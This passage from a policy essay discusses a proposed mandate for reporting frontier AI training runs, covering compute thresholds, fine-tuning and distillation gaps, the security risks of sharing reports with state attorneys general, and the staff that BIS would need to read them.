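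**A change in training methods** is the hardest test. The smaller model in the earlier example would count as 7 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold for advance notice. But if the laboratory had spent enough on AI, its next half-yearly report would include the model and the capacity used to run it internally. A company that trained continuously would report on the same schedule. A small firm, however, could use an outsider's model as a teacher and produce a dangerous model with 5 × 10^24 operations without ever having to report. A threshold low enough to cover that firm would also cover many harmless projects.

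### Objections to any mandate

A threshold this high would require little of small companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* expects only a few companies to be capable of the largest runs, each perhaps once or twice a year. But if a carelessly worded statute made a start-up count the original training of every open model it modifies, a week of cheap fine-tuning could put the start-up above 10^26. Paragraph 3 therefore excludes the original training, although this leaves a gap when a company builds on a powerful model that a foreign developer never reported.

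The security objection is stronger. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a single file of planned runs would learn which companies were about to make an advance and where their machines were. Every extra copy increases the risk. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let any state attorney general opt in to receive reports, so dozens of offices could hold them. The bill tells officials to write rules for submitting sensitive information securely, but hackers have broken into government systems despite good rules. Collecting less is a better protection. The specimen asks for no model weights, code, test prompts or security plans, and the Secretary could delete old notices after a few years. A thief who obtained the rest would still learn something valuable, and Congress would have to accept that risk.

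The last objection, that nobody would read the reports, has some merit because BIS has so few people for its surveys. If each of 15 developers sent two notices and two half-yearly reports, BIS would receive about 60 short documents a year, which a handful of people could manage. Reading red-team reports on every model would take dozens of specialists. Congress should therefore add questions only as it funds staff to read the answers. After an accident, investigators could still use unread notices to look up who trained the model and on which machines, but those notices would not have warned anyone beforehand.
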